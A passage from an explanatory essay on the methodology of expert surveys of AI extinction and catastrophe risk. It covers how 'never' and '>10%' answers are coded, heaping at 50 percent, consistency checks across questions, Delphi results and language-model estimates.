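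Respondents could also tick a box marked "never". For the 90 percent question, 28 people did, and Müller and Bostrom left them out of the averages. The published median of 2075 is therefore the median of people who expect the event at all. If the 28 were counted as later than any date, the median would move to a year such that about 60 percent of the others gave that year or an earlier one. Grace and colleagues kept such people in by entering "never" as 100,000,000 years. Answers to these questions also need more processing than a plain probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the analyst must first fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgment.

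Some surveys ask experts how much they agree with a statement instead of asking for a probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that, in a survey of 111 AI experts, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 2 percent could agree with both statements. The answers show which opinions tend to occur together, but no method can convert them into probabilities.

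### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but says the results are coming soon, so the 2023 answers remain the best large set of researchers' estimates of extinction risk. More recent surveys cover other topics. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, and a researcher could favor slowing down while giving extinction almost any probability above zero.

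*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers between rounds. If developers and governments carry on as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. "Catastrophic" means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

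These answers allow a simple test of consistency. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85 percent.

If the risks were all different names for the same disaster, the chance of at least one happening would be 10 percent. An expert who finds 85 percent absurd must either believe that the risks overlap heavily or have given some of the 10 percent answers as a conventional way of saying "serious but unlikely". Asking the experts for the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens would show which explanation is right.

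Language models can't replace a new expert survey. Kauk put the first extinction question to 241 models in November 2026 and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This close agreement doesn't make 10 percent more credible. Kauk considers the models' answers unlikely to be independent, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The study also averaged five runs per model, which can blur heaps at round numbers, since four runs of 10 and one of 5 appear as a 9.

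### Public figures

Well-known people often give a limit or a range instead of a single number. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure sounds like data but is not based on any. The article also illustrates how estimates change in retelling, since it turns "more than 10%" into "one in ten" and "within the next decade" into "by 2030".

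An answer of ">10%" covers everything from 10% to 100%, so recording it as 10 uses the lowest value in the range. Grace and colleagues did the opposite when they cleaned their data, recording "<20" as 20, the highest value in its range. A better table would have one column for the lower limit and one for the upper.

It would also need a column for the event being forecast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as giving 20 percent that AI "turns out catastrophic". Neither estimate is clearly about extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), uses "catastrophic" for disasters that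 affect about a tenth of humanity and allow eventual recovery. Averaging these figures with Hubinger's would mix the probabilities of at least two different events.

Words leave even more room for interpretation. Christiano spoke in 2023 of "up to a 50-50 chance of doom" and now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. One reader may take "meaningful risk" to mean 2 percent and another 30 percent, so nobody can tell from the two statements whether his estimate has gone up or down.

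### Checks that need no outcome

The easiest way to check a 50 percent answer is to compare it with the same person's other answers, because the data already exist. Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered both an extinction question and a question about five possible outcomes. Suppose a researcher gives the "extremely bad" outcome 5 percent but puts extinction or disempowerment by AI at 50 percent. The five-outcome question assumed that machines will surpass people at every task. To reconcile her answers, she would have to believe there is at least a 47 percent chance that this never happens and be certain that weaker AI would then ruin humanity anyway, or not regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad. Hardly anyone believes either, so her 50 is probably empty. Like Gouret's test with investment returns, this check would also detect empty answers other than 50.

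The timing questions allow a similar check, because the chance that something has happened by a given year cannot fall as the year gets later. On these questions, 196 respondents, or 7 percent, gave probabilities that did fall. About one in four people made the corresponding mistake in the Indian survey of older people described earlier, so AI researchers handle probabilities better than the general public. If these 196 respondents also answered 50 percent to the extinction question unusually often, that would suggest that many of the 50 percent answers are careless.

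The interval reading can also use the timing questions, but for only half of the sample. That half received fixed years and stated three probabilities for each of four tasks. Adding the five outcomes and the extinction question gives at least 18 probabilities per person for inferring how finely they round. The other half named years instead and may have given as few as six probabilities, so they will seem to round more coarsely.

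Repeated surveys test whether a result is stable. On the first question, the mean was 15.7 percent in 2022 and 16.2 percent in 2023, and the median was 5 percent both times. This suggests that the result doesn't depend much on who was sampled, but it is little evidence that the answers reflect beliefs, since a habit of answering 5 or 50 would be just as stable. Answers to the question with five outcomes were less stable. The median stayed at 5 percent, but the share of people who gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent.

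A good chart can show more than such summaries. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) plots every respondent's answer to the 2022 version of the survey, ordered by the probability they gave to the worst outcome. In such a chart, a heap of identical answers appears as a flat step, and the step's width shows the share of respondents who gave that number.

Asking the same people twice would be even more informative. At Harvard, 61 percent chose the same range before and after the event, but they had heard an hour of arguments in between. If researchers answered again after a month without such an event, those with a real estimate should give roughly the same number, while those who made one up on the spot should vary more, unless they answer 50 each time.

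Forecasts about the near future eventually have outcomes. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, such as building a payment website from scratch, and many respondents gave the chance that AI could do them within ten years. In 2033 analysts can check whether the tasks given a 50 percent chance were achieved more often than tasks in general, to estimate how many of those fifties were empty. An earlier count would be misleading. A task can succeed at any time but can't be counted as a failure until the deadline, so the count would include only successes.

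Good results on such tasks wouldn't prove that the same people can judge the risk of extinction, but bad results would be a warning. According to Kestin and Soares, AI reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted.

The most direct check is to ask the Health and Retirement Study's follow-up question, which asks whether a 50 means equal chances or "unsure". If a tenth of the researchers answered 50 and 62.5 percent of that group were unsure, as with the question about mutual funds, excluding the unsure answers would lower the mean from 16.2 to 13.9 percent. The mean would stay at 16.2 percent if none of that group were unsure and fall to 12.4 percent if all of them were.

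In an AI survey, the follow-up should go to everyone, because people can also answer 10 to mean "I don't know". The follow-up should also let people give a range, so that the analyst keeps the rough estimates of those who are unsure.
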